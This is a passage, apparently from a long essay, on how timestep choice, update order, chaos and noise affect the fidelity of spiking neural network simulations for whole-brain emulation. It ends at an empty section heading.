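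A benchmark in *EvtSNN*, which used two fully connected layers of neurons, also found that the fastest simulator depended on the size of the network. Its event-driven simulator was the fastest for networks of hundreds of neurons, but the clock-driven Brian2 was faster for larger ones. Brian2 ran with a step of 1 millisecond, which was long enough to change the firing pattern in the earlier comparison, so some of its speed came at the expense of accuracy.

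Cessac and colleagues reduce the computation that frequent inputs require by allowing a neuron's entry in the list to be a time before which it cannot fire, instead of a predicted spike time. The program returns to the neuron at that time and calculates again. An inhibitory input can only delay the next spike, so the old entry remains valid and needs no recalculation. The program can also make any neuron clock-driven by entering the next tick as its earliest possible firing time, so clock-driven and event-driven neurons can share a network.

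### A separate step for each neuron

A simulator can't predict detailed neurons exactly, but it can still do less work while little is happening. A variable-step solver estimates the error it makes in each step. If the estimate is above a chosen tolerance, it repeats the step with a shorter one, and if the estimate is well below, it lengthens the next step. *NeuroML-DB*, a database of neuron models, counted the steps taken by NEURON, a simulator for biologically detailed cells. Each model needed a fairly steady number of steps per millisecond between spikes and many more during a spike.

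A single variable step shared by a whole network would rarely be long because, as Zheng and colleagues note, the fastest-changing neuron would determine its length, and in a large network some neuron is nearly always firing. Lytton and Hines (2005), in *Independent variable time-step integration of individual neurons for network simulations*, therefore gave each neuron its own solver. Neurons at rest take long steps and excited ones take short steps, and an incoming spike restarts only the solver of the neuron that receives it. Their best case was a chain in which activity passes from one group of neurons to the next while the rest of the network is quiet, and their worst was a network of mutually inhibiting neurons that fall into synchrony. Each restart also forces a few short steps, so frequent inputs cancel much of the gain in speed. ModelDB's *Local variable time step method*, an entry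 in a public archive of neural models, recommends the method for medium-sized networks in which the time between a neuron's inputs is much longer than a typical fixed step.

Zheng and colleagues divide voltage, instead of time, into equal intervals. Within each interval, they replace the curve relating current to voltage with a straight line, which turns the neuron into a leaky neuron whose equation has a known solution. The program calculates when the voltage will leave the interval, switches to the next straight line and repeats. A fast-changing voltage crosses intervals quickly, so the time steps shorten automatically. If the voltage will never leave its interval, the neuron is at rest and the program calculates no step.

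The error of voltage stepping falls with the square of the voltage interval's width. In simulations by Kaabi, Tonnelier and Martinez (2011), the error fell at the same rate when the neurons were connected in a network. The method can also handle Hodgkin-Huxley-type neurons, but the program then has to divide up the possible values of all their variables together. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this on a two-variable model by cutting the plane of possible values into triangles. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons have four variables, and the number of pieces grows rapidly with each added variable.

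### Neurons at different times

When neurons take separate steps, they no longer share a simulated time. According to NEURON's *CVode* documentation, "cells are generally at different times" under this method, because each advance changes only the cell that is furthest behind. Suppose a quiet neuron has just taken a single step from 20 to 28 milliseconds, while a firing neuron has reached 20.3 milliseconds and is advancing by a few hundredths of a millisecond at a time. If the program stops then, the computer's memory contains one neuron's state at 28 milliseconds and the other's at 20.3, but no state of the whole network at either time. To produce one, NEURON has to interpolate all the cells to a common time.

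Exact event-driven simulation has the same property. Just after A fires in the earlier example, the program has updated A and B to 1.823 milliseconds, but its stored state for C is still from time zero. It doesn't update C until C fires or receives a spike. Even fixed-step simulators allow small differences in simulated time between neurons when they run on many processors. Each neuron can take several steps independently, as long as all the neurons stop to exchange spikes at intervals no longer than the shortest transmission delay.

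A neuron that has run ahead may have missed an input. If the solver has already taken the quiet neuron to 28 milliseconds and a spike is due there at 24, the program has to undo part of the long step. It interpolates the neuron's state back to 24 milliseconds, applies the spike and restarts the solver from there. The program did calculate the original stretch from 24 to 28 milliseconds, but that stretch is not part of the final simulated history.

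Magalhães, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *Fully-Asynchronous Fully-Implicit Variable-Order Variable-Timestep Simulation of Neural Networks*, judged that this kind of rollback would cause an infeasible cascade of corrections in large networks. Rollback had already made simulations of small networks on a single machine much faster. On several machines, however, a neuron may have sent spikes during the stretch that the program has to undo. The program must then withdraw those spikes and roll back the neurons that received them, which may have sent spikes of their own that must also be withdrawn.

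They adopted a scheme that never has to move a neuron back to an earlier time. Each neuron advances only to the time before which no further spike can reach it. That limit depends on the simulated times of the neurons that can send it spikes and on the transmission delays. If the only neuron that could send it a spike has reached 20.3 milliseconds and the delay is 2 milliseconds, the neuron can advance to 22.3 milliseconds. The program always advances the neuron that is furthest behind. In tests on up to 65,536 detailed neurons, this was 65 to 544 times as fast as existing methods when the neurons fired once every four seconds. At 6.5 spikes a second it was 1.8 to 7.7 times as fast, and at 38 it was at most twice as fast.

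The gain from event-driven simulation depends mainly on how often inputs interrupt a neuron. Magalhães and colleagues could guarantee a gain when a neuron received fewer than about 1,000 inputs a second, and the neurons in their model of 219,000 cells from rodent cortex received 94 on average. Brette and colleagues' estimate of 10,000 inputs a second is about ten times that limit, so the gain might disappear in an emulation of a whole brain.

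### Accurate spikes, missing voltages

For the example neuron with a constant drive, an exact event-driven program calculates the state 72 times in a simulated second, once for each spike, and gets every spike time right. A fixed-step program with exact integration and a 0.1-millisecond step calculates 10,000 voltages in the same second, nearly all of them between spikes. It therefore computes far more of the neuron's continuous course, but its spike times are less accurate, and the 72nd spike comes 2.7 milliseconds late.

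The event-driven run represents each interval between spikes with a starting value and a formula. The formula determines the voltage at every instant, while a list of voltages recorded at each tick leaves gaps. A programmer can evaluate the formula for any moment without affecting the run, but the computer doesn't calculate these values unless someone requests them. The two kinds of program differ most for neurons that receive few inputs. Either kind updates a neuron that receives 10,000 inputs a second about every tenth of a millisecond.

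A simulation can have both accurate spikes and intermediate voltages, as fixed-step runs with off-grid spikes do, but having one doesn't guarantee the other. A builder who wants to reproduce behaviour will care mostly about the spikes, while on some theories of consciousness the voltage between spikes may matter apart from its effect on them.

Skipping the intermediate voltages leaves behaviour unchanged only if neurons affect each other through spikes alone. *Event-Based Update of Synapses in Voltage-Based Learning Rules* states that without gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, neurons don't interact between spikes, so a program can advance them independently. But according to Viéville and Cessac, many local connections in the cortex are gap junctions, especially between cells of the same type. Current flows through them whenever two connected neurons differ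 in voltage, even when neither is firing. An emulation that includes gap junctions therefore has to track the voltage between spikes to get the spikes right.

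## What changes when every neuron is updated at once?

A fixed-step simulation usually updates all its neurons at once, from the same earlier state, whereas a brain has no clock that keeps its neurons in step. Updating them all at once can change how even a two-unit network behaves.

Suppose two units both start off, and each turns on when the other is off and turns off when the other is on. In a synchronous update, both units turn on at the first step and off at the next, and they keep alternating forever. In an asynchronous update, the program updates one unit at a time. The first unit turns on, the second stays off because the first is now on, and neither changes again. The rule and the starting state are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the update schedule.

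### The flicker and the length of the step

The flickering rule is Euler's rule with a very long step. To see this, let each unit have an activity level that moves gradually towards a target, with time constant τ. The target for the first unit, f(y), is 1 while the other unit's activity y is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Hahne, Dahmen and colleagues (2016), in *Integration of continuous-time dynamics in a spiking neural network simulator*, treat networks of this general kind, called rate models, in which continuous activity levels take the place of spikes. Without noise, the Euler update for the first unit's activity x is

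x(t + h) = x(t) + (h/τ)(−x(t) + f(y(t)))

When h equals τ, the two x(t) terms cancel and x(t + h) equals f(y(t)), which is the synchronous rule from the toy case. Each unit jumps all the way to its target, which depends on the other unit's previous state.

With a shorter step, each unit covers only part of the distance. If both start at zero, they rise together past one half, fall back below it, and then alternate between one level above one half and one below. The gap between these levels settles at h/(2τ − h), so for short steps it shrinks in proportion to the step. As the step approaches zero, both units settle at one half.

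Computing the decay more accurately doesn't remove the flicker. Hahne and colleagues also describe an "exponential Euler" rule, which computes each unit's own decay exactly but holds the input from other units fixed during the step. With this rule, the swing is still 0.46 when h equals τ, because each unit responds to an out-of-date value of the other.

Exact ties are presumably rare in a brain, so suppose instead that the second unit starts slightly ahead, at 0.01. In the exact solution, it reaches one half before the first unit does, the first unit falls back, and the second unit wins. The table compares this result with two simulations, one that updates the units together and one that updates them in turn, always starting with the first unit.

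| Step | Swing from a level start, updated together | Second unit 0.01 ahead, updated together | Second unit 0.01 ahead, updated in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 1 | endless flicker | first unit wins |
| 0.1τ | 0.053 | endless flicker | first unit wins |
| 0.01τ | 0.005 | second unit wins | second unit wins |
| Exact solution | 0 | second unit wins | second unit wins |

At a step of 0.1τ, both units pass one half in the same step, so the synchronous simulation loses the second unit's lead. Updating the units in turn makes the wrong one win, because the first passes one half before the program reaches the second. A step of 0.01τ, which is 0.1 milliseconds for a neuron with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, gives the right winner under either schedule. But at that step, the synchronous simulation would still lose a lead of 0.001. If two groups of neurons competed this way to choose between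 two actions, the emulated person might hesitate where the original would have acted.

### Memories that never settle

The same thing happens in larger networks. The best-known case is the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of memory in which each neuron is either firing (+1) or silent (−1). Updating a neuron sets it to the sign of its net input, which is the weighted sum of the other neurons' states. With suitable weights, a stored memory is a pattern that no update changes, and a network that starts from a damaged copy usually moves to the nearest stored pattern. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) describes Hopfield's own version, in which each step updates one randomly chosen neuron.

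This version always settles if each connection has the same strength in both directions. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) sets out the proof using an energy, a number that depends on the state of the whole network. If a neuron's state s disagrees in sign with its net input u, flipping the neuron changes the energy by 2su, which is negative. Since every flip lowers the energy and the network has finitely many states, the flips must eventually stop.

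The calculation assumes that the other neurons stay as they are during the flip. In the two-unit network, each connection has a weight of −1 and the energy is the product of the two units' states. With both units silent the energy is +1, and turning on either one would lower it to −1. Turning on both leaves it at +1, so the pair can alternate between both silent and both active indefinitely without losing energy.

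According to *Learning About Learning* (2026), a network with symmetric weights that updates synchronously settles into either a fixed pattern or a cycle of two states. If each connection has the opposite sign in the reverse direction, the network can cycle through four states. *Hopfield Networks in Non-volatile Memory* (2026) reports that synchronous updates let hardware do more work in parallel, but the network often falls quickly into an endless loop.

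Still, many networks work whether their neurons update all at once or at different times. *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks* (2022) describes a network that moves between stored states in response to a sequence of inputs. When each neuron had only a 10 per cent chance of updating at each step, the network still reached the right states. It needed several updates instead of one, so the researchers extended each input from 10 steps to 40.

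Simultaneous updating also looks more dangerous in Hopfield neurons than it would be in a brain simulation. Hopfield neurons jump all the way to a new state at each update, as the two units do when h equals τ, and a programmer can't shorten that step. In a model with continuous voltages, the programmer can shorten the step and see whether an oscillation shrinks.

### A dispute about cooperation

A similar question caused a dispute in the study of social behaviour. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a model in which players on a square grid either cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, every player copies the highest-scoring player in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors coexisted in elaborate, changing patterns, which suggested that having fixed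 neighbours can sustain cooperation.

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary games and computer simulations*, reran Nowak and May's model on a grid of 99 by 99 players, starting with a single defector in the centre. With synchronous updating, they reproduced the original symmetrical pattern after 217 generations. They then divided time into intervals so short that at most one player changed in each. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. Huberman and Glance argued that natural systems seldom have a global clock, so a simulation of one should update its elements asynchronously unless someone can show that a clock exists.

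Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994), in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*, replied that their essential results remain valid in continuous time. When players copy their best neighbour, the update schedule strongly affects cooperation in a limited range of payoffs, which includes Huberman and Glance's game. For most payoffs, the two schedules give similar results.

The dispute is therefore a reason to test a model under both schedules, but not to assume that synchronous updating is always misleading. The voltages of all the neurons in a brain drift at the same time, rather than one after another, and signals between neurons take time to arrive. When Huberman and Glance let players act on out-of-date scores, cooperation increased with the length of the delay, even though the updates were still asynchronous. A model can thus be wrong because it omits a real delay, as well as because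 it adds an artificial clock.

### Spikes on the same tick

In a spiking network, the clock can create synchrony even if the order of updates has no effect. Two of the earlier example neurons, one starting at 0 millivolts and the other at 0.1, reach the threshold after 13.863 and 13.813 milliseconds. In the exact solution, they keep firing 0.05 milliseconds apart indefinitely. A simulation with a step of 0.1 milliseconds assigns both spikes to the tick at 13.9 and resets both neurons there. This rounding makes their voltages identical, and because their inputs are identical too, they fire together from then on.

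In *Precise spike timing with exact subthreshold integration in discrete time network simulations*, Morrison, Hake and colleagues call this "artificial synchronisation" and warn that it may distort how a network model synchronises. Their remedy is to record spike times between the ticks, as described earlier.

Hansel and colleagues showed in 1998 that a naive simulation on a time grid produces spurious effects. Cessac and Viéville (2007) summarise the study's explanation in *On Dynamics of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks with Conductance Based Synapses*. An error in one neuron's firing time makes that neuron's voltage wrong after the reset, and its connections then pass the error on to other neurons. Hansel and colleagues proposed interpolating the spike times to reduce the error. Cessac and Viéville point out that the study simulated only identical excitatory neurons, which all push each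 other towards firing. They show that in networks with other connections, the error can grow or die away, depending on the synaptic strengths.

Brette and colleagues looked for such effects in a small network of 225 neurons, arranged 15 by 15, in which each neuron excited all the others after a delay of 0.2 milliseconds. Every neuron also received its own random input of about 250 spikes a second, and these inputs were the same in every run. They were the main influence on the network, with each input spike raising a neuron's voltage by a tenth of the distance from rest to threshold. A spike from inside the network had less than a tenth of that effect, but if slightly more than half the neurons fired at once, their combined spikes would lift any other neuron from rest to threshold.

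Occasionally, all or most of the neurons fired together in a network-wide discharge. When the researchers changed the timestep, or switched from a fixed-step to an event-driven program, some discharges came later, others disappeared, and new ones appeared. The researchers attributed this to small differences in spike times caused by rounding to the grid. In a single neuron, such differences had left the firing statistics unchanged over long periods, but in the network they determined whether more than two hundred neurons fired together at a particular moment.

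### Networks that must repeat themselves

Cessac and Viéville also proved a more general result for networks without noise and with constant input, in which spikes take effect only at multiples of a small interval. Except for special values of the synaptic strengths, such a network eventually settles into a periodic orbit, repeating the same sequence of spikes.

In simple leaky neurons, a reset erases the neuron's earlier voltage. If every neuron fires at least once in any stretch of T steps, the network's present state therefore depends only on which neurons fired in each of the last T steps. With N neurons, there are at most 2^(NT) such histories, so one must eventually recur. Because nothing in the network is random, the network then repeats what it did after that history first occurred.

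For 225 neurons and 100 steps, the number of possible histories has more than 6,700 digits. Cessac (2011), in *Statistics of spike trains in conductance-based neural networks*, notes that periodic orbits can have periods longer than any computation could run, and that these periods increase as the timestep decreases. He attributes the orbits to the artificial synchrony created by aligning different neurons' spikes on a grid. Adding noise to the voltages and reset values removes the effect.

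An emulated person is therefore unlikely to get stuck in a loop for this reason. A brain's input changes all the time, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions, and a builder could add noise to the model. Besides, any program with finite memory, constant input and no randomness must eventually repeat a state, whether or not it uses a grid.

### Why the order of updates often makes no difference

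The main reply to worries about synchronous updating is that real signals take time to travel. If every transmission delay is at least one timestep, neurons can't influence each other within a step. This also allows a fixed-step simulation to place spikes between updates.

The program can therefore update neuron A before neuron B, B before A, or both at once on different processors, and get the same results. Synchronous and asynchronous updating differed in the two-unit case because only the asynchronous schedule let the second unit use the first unit's new value. With a long enough delay, the new value isn't due to arrive yet, so both schedules use the old one.

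Some oscillations come from the model rather than from simulation error, so a shorter timestep won't remove them. For example, if the two gradual units have a transmission delay of 0.1τ and start at the same value, each keeps rising for 0.1τ after the other has passed one half, and each overshoots again on the way down. The exact solution swings by about 0.095 indefinitely.

The reply also doesn't cover spike-time rounding. In Brette and colleagues' network, the 0.2-millisecond delay was twice the longest timestep, so the order of updates could not have changed the discharges. Forcing spikes onto shared ticks was enough to change them. A builder who wants to avoid artificial synchrony still has to use a finer grid or record spike times between ticks, even if every delay is long enough to make the order of updates irrelevant.

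The condition also applies to the shortest delay in the network. A single connection with a delay shorter than the timestep breaks it, and the builder then has to shorten the timestep, lengthen that delay or treat the connection separately.

### Connections without a delay

Some connections have no delay. A gap junction is a direct electrical connection between two neurons, so each cell's voltage affects the other's throughout the step.

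Suppose one cell is at 10 millivolts and its neighbour is at 0, each moves towards the other at a rate of a tenth of the difference per millisecond, and nothing else affects them. After 1 millisecond, the first cell should be at 9.094 millivolts. Suppose a program instead takes a single 1-millisecond step and updates the cells one at a time, holding the other cell's voltage fixed during each update. It gets 9.048 for the first cell if it updates that cell first, and 9.139 if it updates the neighbour first and then uses the neighbour's new voltage. The order of updates changes the answer, although the difference shrinks with a shorter step.

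Hahne and colleagues extend waveform relaxation, a method the NEST simulator already used for gap junctions, to rate models whose units affect each other instantly. The program first calculates how each cell changes over a short interval, based on a guess about what the other cells will do. It then repeats the calculation using the latest results until they barely change. In the example, the first pass treats the neighbour's voltage as fixed and gives 9.048 millivolts. The second uses the neighbour's calculated rise and gives 9.095, which reduces the error from 0.045 millivolts to less than 0.002. The calculation for each cell uses results from the previous pass, so it doesn't matter which cell the program calculates first.

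Simulating gap junctions takes more communication than simulating spikes, because each cell's voltage depends continuously on the voltages of the cells it is joined to. The repeated passes let processors exchange voltages for a whole stretch of time at once, instead of one value at every step.

Repeating the updates doesn't help if the model has no consistent solution. Cessac describes a loop in which one neuron instantly excites a second, which instantly inhibits the first. For some synaptic strengths, the first neuron's spike makes the second fire, which prevents the first from firing at that same instant. The first neuron then fires only if it doesn't, so no order of updates can give a consistent answer. The paradox arises because the model leaves out the time that real spikes take to rise and travel.

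### Simultaneous in simulated time

Even a synchronous update is rarely simultaneous in the computer. A single processor works through the neurons one after another, and in a large simulation each of many processors works through its own share. The update counts as synchronous because every new state is calculated from the old states. Programs commonly keep two lists, one with the old states and one with the new. For the two flickering units, the program reads in the old list that the second unit is off and writes "on" for the first in the new list. It then reads from the old list, where the first unit is still off, and writes "on" for the second. The new list replaces the old one only when both entries are complete.

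If the programmer kept only one list, the first unit's new value would overwrite its old value before the second unit's turn. The updates would then be asynchronous, and the unit that happened to come first in memory would always win. *Efficient event-driven retrieval in high-capacity kernel Hopfield networks* (2026) avoids a fixed order by shuffling the neurons before each round of sequential updates.

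With two lists, the order of calculation doesn't affect the result. But partway through the update, the memory contains the next state of some neurons and only the present state of others. These partly updated states exist only in clock time, because in simulated time all the neurons move from one tick to the next together. Some people count these states against an emulation, a claim discussed in a later section.

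## Why do runs with different timesteps diverge, and does neural noise make the difference harmless?

Suppose a builder runs the same emulation twice from the same saved state, once with a step of 0.1 milliseconds and once with 0.05. At first the runs differ only slightly in voltages and spike times. In a single neuron with a fixed input, the leak shrinks these differences, but in a network they can spread from neuron to neuron faster than the leaks shrink them.

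### What a smaller error gains

While a difference is small, it usually grows or shrinks exponentially. If two runs differ by δ₀ at the start, then after a time t they differ by about

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. For a leaky neuron between spikes, λ is −1/τ, so differences die away. A system with a positive λ is chaotic. Its equations contain no randomness, but nobody can predict it far ahead because errors too small to measure eventually become large. The difference between two runs stops growing once they differ as much as unrelated runs would.

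The time until the difference reaches some size Δ is

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Making the initial error ten times smaller therefore adds ln 10/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to this time, however small the error already was. If λ is 50 per second, for example, an initial error of 0.001 millivolts grows to 1 millivolt in 138 milliseconds, and each tenfold reduction in the error adds 46 milliseconds. Even an error of 10⁻¹⁵ millivolts, the limit that Morrison and colleagues reached for a neuron that never fires, would grow to 1 millivolt in about 0.7 seconds. A simulation makes new errors at every step, but the earliest ones have the longest time to grow, so the estimate changes little.

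Keeping two runs together for a minute at this λ would require an initial error of about 10⁻¹³⁰³ millivolts. With Euler's rule, a tenfold smaller error takes ten times as many steps, so each extra second of agreement would multiply the number of steps by more than 10²¹. For a model with exact solutions, a programmer could store every voltage to 1,300 digits, which would be slow but feasible. That would reproduce the model's exact course but not the brain's, because no scan could measure the starting voltages to 1,300 digits.

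### Networks that amplify one spike

This applies to a brain only if λ is positive there. Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky showed in 1996 that λ can be extremely large in what they called balanced networks. Each neuron receives strong excitation and strong inhibition that nearly cancel, and it fires when chance fluctuations tip the balance. Their model neurons were simple units that were either on or off.

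Small differences grow in these networks because of how random changes in a unit's inputs add up. Suppose a fraction D of the units differ between two runs, and each unit has K inputs with strengths proportional to 1/√K. About KD of a unit's inputs then differ, some upwards and some downwards, so its total input differs by roughly √D. The unit changes state if its input was within that distance of the threshold, which has a probability also proportional to √D. Leaving constants aside, a difference in one unit per million becomes one per thousand after a round of updates, and about 3 per cent after the next. This growth is faster than exponential, and λ is infinite in the limit of a very large network. Even an unlimited reduction in the initial error would then delay divergence by only a limited time.

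Real neurons are not on-off units, and the review *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* notes that balanced random networks become chaotic if their connections are strong enough. More detailed models also suggest chaos. In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) simulated a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, with long-range connections taken from a scan of a human brain. They ran the network without noise or sensory input, then repeated the run with one extra spike in one neuron of the frontal cortex. On average, the total electrical activity took 400 milliseconds to diverge by one standard deviation, and eventually the activity of every neuron changed. Removing a spike had the same effect. Adding a single synaptic input, a much weaker disturbance, took longer to spread and often changed nothing.

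Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, tested a disturbance much closer to a timestep error. Their model of a small piece of rat cortex has 31,346 neurons with realistic branching shapes and about 36 million synapses. They switched off all its sources of noise and gave every neuron a tiny pulse of current, which shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. The voltages eventually diverged from those in an undisturbed run about as far as they did with the noise on. Rounding spikes up to a grid of 0.1 milliseconds delays them by 0.05 milliseconds on average, so a change of timestep disturbs a network at least as much as this pulse did.

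They also separated the effect of the network from that of the single neurons. They recorded every spike in one run and replayed the recording to each neuron's synapses in a second run, so that a neuron's errors could no longer affect its neighbours. An extra spike or a small pulse then caused only a brief disturbance, so the lasting difference comes from the network's feedback.

In a model with random synapses, starting two runs from the same random seed doesn't give them the same noise for long. An additional spike at a synapse uses up a random number, so every later spike there receives a different one. Runs with different timesteps may then diverge because of this shift in the random numbers. Nolte and colleagues therefore repeated the test with synapses that use no random numbers, and found a similar divergence.

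*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) provides evidence from living brains too. The team recorded from inside neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike causes about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it reaches, and they detected a rise in the firing of the surrounding network after a single spike. According to their analysis, this amplification makes each neuron's voltage fluctuate by several millivolts in a way that carries no information. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, because the large, fast voltage changes that could make individual spike times reliable were very rare in their recordings.

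### Stable until a spike goes missing

A negative λ doesn't guarantee that runs stay together. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, studied networks of up to 100,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that inhibit one another. The neurons fired irregularly, as in the cortex, but every Lyapunov exponent was negative except the zero exponent for a shift in time, so sufficiently small errors died away. When Monteforte and Wolf suppressed a single spike, the neurons it would have inhibited fired slightly more and inhibited others in turn, and the total number of spikes soon returned to normal. But the detailed state of the network diverged exponentially from its original course, at a rate of about 0.9Kν, where K is the number of inputs per neuron and ν is the firing rate. With 1,000 inputs and 10 spikes a second, the difference grows tenfold every quarter of a millisecond.

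Monteforte and Wolf picture the possible states of such a network as a tangle of tubes. All states inside one tube converge on the same course, while neighbouring tubes separate exponentially. They nudged the network in random directions and found that a nudge of size ε caused divergence with probability

P = 1 − e^(−ε/r)

where r is the typical radius of a tube. A nudge a thousand times smaller than the radius therefore has about one chance in a thousand of causing divergence. A simulation nudges the network at every step. If each nudge counted separately, a run with errors of that size would leave its tube after about a thousand steps, which is a tenth of a second with a step of 0.1 milliseconds.

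The tubes also become narrower in larger networks, in proportion to 1/√(KN), where N is the number of neurons. If this relation extends to the scale of a brain, a hundred billion neurons with 10,000 inputs each would have tubes 10,000 times narrower than a network of 10,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each, at the same firing rate. *Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) later located the tubes' boundaries at collisions between spikes. When an inhibitory spike reaches a neuron just as it is about to fire, a tiny shift in timing determines whether it fires. Rounding spike times can reverse the outcome of such a collision even when the voltages are exact.

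How sharply a neuron's voltage rises at the start of a spike affects which kind of instability a network has. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf, 2024) describes a neuron model in which this sharpness can be changed with almost no effect on the neuron's behaviour near rest. In inhibitory networks, sharper spikes first increased λ, then reduced it, and finally made it negative. With sharp spikes, a network could be nearly stable for long periods, interrupted by short bursts in which a few neurons strongly amplified errors. Networks with strong enough excitation stayed chaotic however sharp the spikes were. Replacing Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with leaky ones, which fire the instant they reach the threshold, may therefore change how quickly timestep errors grow, as well as the errors themselves.

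Throughout these changes, the distribution of firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes remained almost the same. This supports the hope that a network can keep its statistics even when its exact trajectory changes. But two networks can have the same firing rates and irregularity and still respond very differently to a disturbance, so a statistical match has to include how the network responds as well as how often its neurons fire.

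### A standard the brain itself would fail

With ordinary computer arithmetic, long runs of any brain-like network therefore can't achieve a trajectory match, meaning the same sequence of spikes and states as in the exact model. But a trajectory match may be an unreasonable requirement. When Nolte and colleagues saved the state of their noisy model and restarted it twice with different random numbers, the voltages were more than halfway to their final separation within 20 milliseconds. After about 400 milliseconds, the two runs were no more alike than runs with different starting states. If a living brain behaves similarly, rewinding it by a second and letting it run again would also produce different spikes.

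The alternative is a statistical match, in which the emulation has the same range of behaviours as the original, with the same probabilities. Turing (1950) proposed something like this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He was replying to the objection that a machine with discrete states can't mimic a nervous system, because a nervous system is continuous and a small error in the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. He grants that the two kinds of machine differ, and takes as his example the differential analyser, a mechanical or electrical device that solved equations with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer can't predict exactly which answer a particular analyser will give for π. But it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find it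 very hard to tell the two machines apart.

Only the typed answers count in Turing's imitation game, so the reply covers behaviour but not experience. It also needs to be extended for a brain, because the analyser's answer to one question doesn't affect the next, whereas a person's answer affects what they do afterwards. An emulation must therefore have the right probabilities for each action given everything that has happened to it so far, which is much harder to check than five numbers.

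The nervous system is also less purely continuous than the objection assumes. According to *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, an essay on the history of this question, Turing wrote in 1948 that brains are probably continuous machines but resemble much discrete machinery. The essay argues that brains are neither analog nor digital computers, because their main signals are firing rates, which vary by degrees but consist of separate spikes.

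Izhikevich and Edelman left open what their one-spike experiment implies. It could mean that individual spikes are too volatile to matter and only statistical patterns count, or that every spike helps to determine what the brain does next. Some evidence from animals supports the second reading. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating a single neuron in a rat's motor cortex moved a whisker. The two readings are compatible, though. A single spike may determine which of several words a person says, even if that person might well have said any of them.

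### Errors smaller than the brain's noise

Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition of simulation requires the model's state to stay within a fixed tolerance of the original's. They note that a chaotic system can't meet this requirement for long, and that even three neurons can be chaotic. They suggest that a softer definition may be possible, in which the errors in the model and its parameters are smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then be "practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system". Noise already affects which of many possible courses the brain takes, and a small enough additional error would only change which one.

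The amount of noise in a brain makes this plausible. A synapse does not always release its chemical transmitter when a spike arrives. Nolte and colleagues cite a release probability of about 50 per cent for one type of connection in slices of rat cortex, and an estimate of only about 10 per cent in the living animal, which would mean that about nine spikes in ten have no effect at such a synapse. A fixed-step simulation seems almost perfect by comparison, since it misses one spike in 20,000 in a typical network, by NEST's figure.

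Timestep errors should be compared with this kind of noise, which comes from the random behaviour of molecules. The fluctuations of several millivolts that London and colleagues inferred are unsuitable for this comparison because they already include the network's amplification. The network also amplifies timestep errors, so an error may start far smaller than those fluctuations and grow to match them.

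### Shores's argument for noise

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that noise limits the precision of any analog device, so a digital device can match it by making the gaps between its values as small as the noise. In *Misbehaving Machines* (2011), the philosopher Corry Shores objects that this treats a difference in kind as a difference in amount, because the intervals between spikes and the strengths of synapses vary continuously. He also rejects treating noise merely as an allowance for error. He cites research on artificial networks in which analog noise helped learning more than digital noise did, and proposes an "argument for noise", which holds that an emulation needs continuous random variation.

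He also argues that neural noise may be too wild to simulate. It often has a 1/f spectrum, meaning slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, he associates such noise with extreme events and long-lasting after-effects. An emulation subject to this noise might drift so far from the original that it became a different person.

Shores is right that a builder can't leave the noise out. Izhikevich and Edelman's untrained network fell silent within seconds unless its synapses released transmitter at random. But the rest of the argument is weaker. A program can approximate 1/f noise over any finite range of frequencies by adding together random fluctuations of different speeds, and the physical limits on a neuron's voltage also limit the size of its fluctuations. Ordinary computer numbers can represent voltage differences far smaller than any known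 neural process could distinguish.

His own example of a slot machine counts against the worry about drift. He asks whether a faithful copy of the machine should produce the same results as the original or its own unpredictable ones. If the goal is to copy the machine's randomness, a copy that pays out on different pulls is a success as long as the odds are the same. Two continuations of one biological brain with different noise would drift apart in the same way, so the drift can't show that the conversion to digital steps lost something.

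Shores reports an argument for analog computation from computability theory, Hava Siegelmann's claim that ideal analog networks can compute things no digital computer can. Their extra power comes from infinite precision, because a single connection strength with infinitely many digits can store an infinite table of answers, including answers to problems no program can solve. If a brain worked like this, no timestep and no finite number of digits would be enough to emulate it.

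Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise removes that power, reducing such networks to the power of finite automata, machines with a fixed, finite number of states. With noise, states that are too close together lead to nearly the same range of outcomes, so a network that must answer reliably can use only finitely many differences between states. Maass and Sontag (1999), in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize arbitrary regular languages*, found a stricter limit for noise that can occasionally push the network almost anywhere. Such a network can reliably report whether its last three inputs were all ones, but it can't keep track indefinitely of whether the number of ones so far is even, because the noise eventually erases the memory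 of earlier inputs.

These theorems answer the claim about extra computing power, and Shores himself cites Whit Schonbein for a similar conclusion. However, they apply to networks with continuous values that change in discrete time steps, so they don't directly cover a system that is also continuous in time. They also concern which tasks a network can perform reliably, so they don't guarantee that a particular timestep will give an emulated person the right probabilities of saying one thing or another.

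### Is the computed course a possible one?

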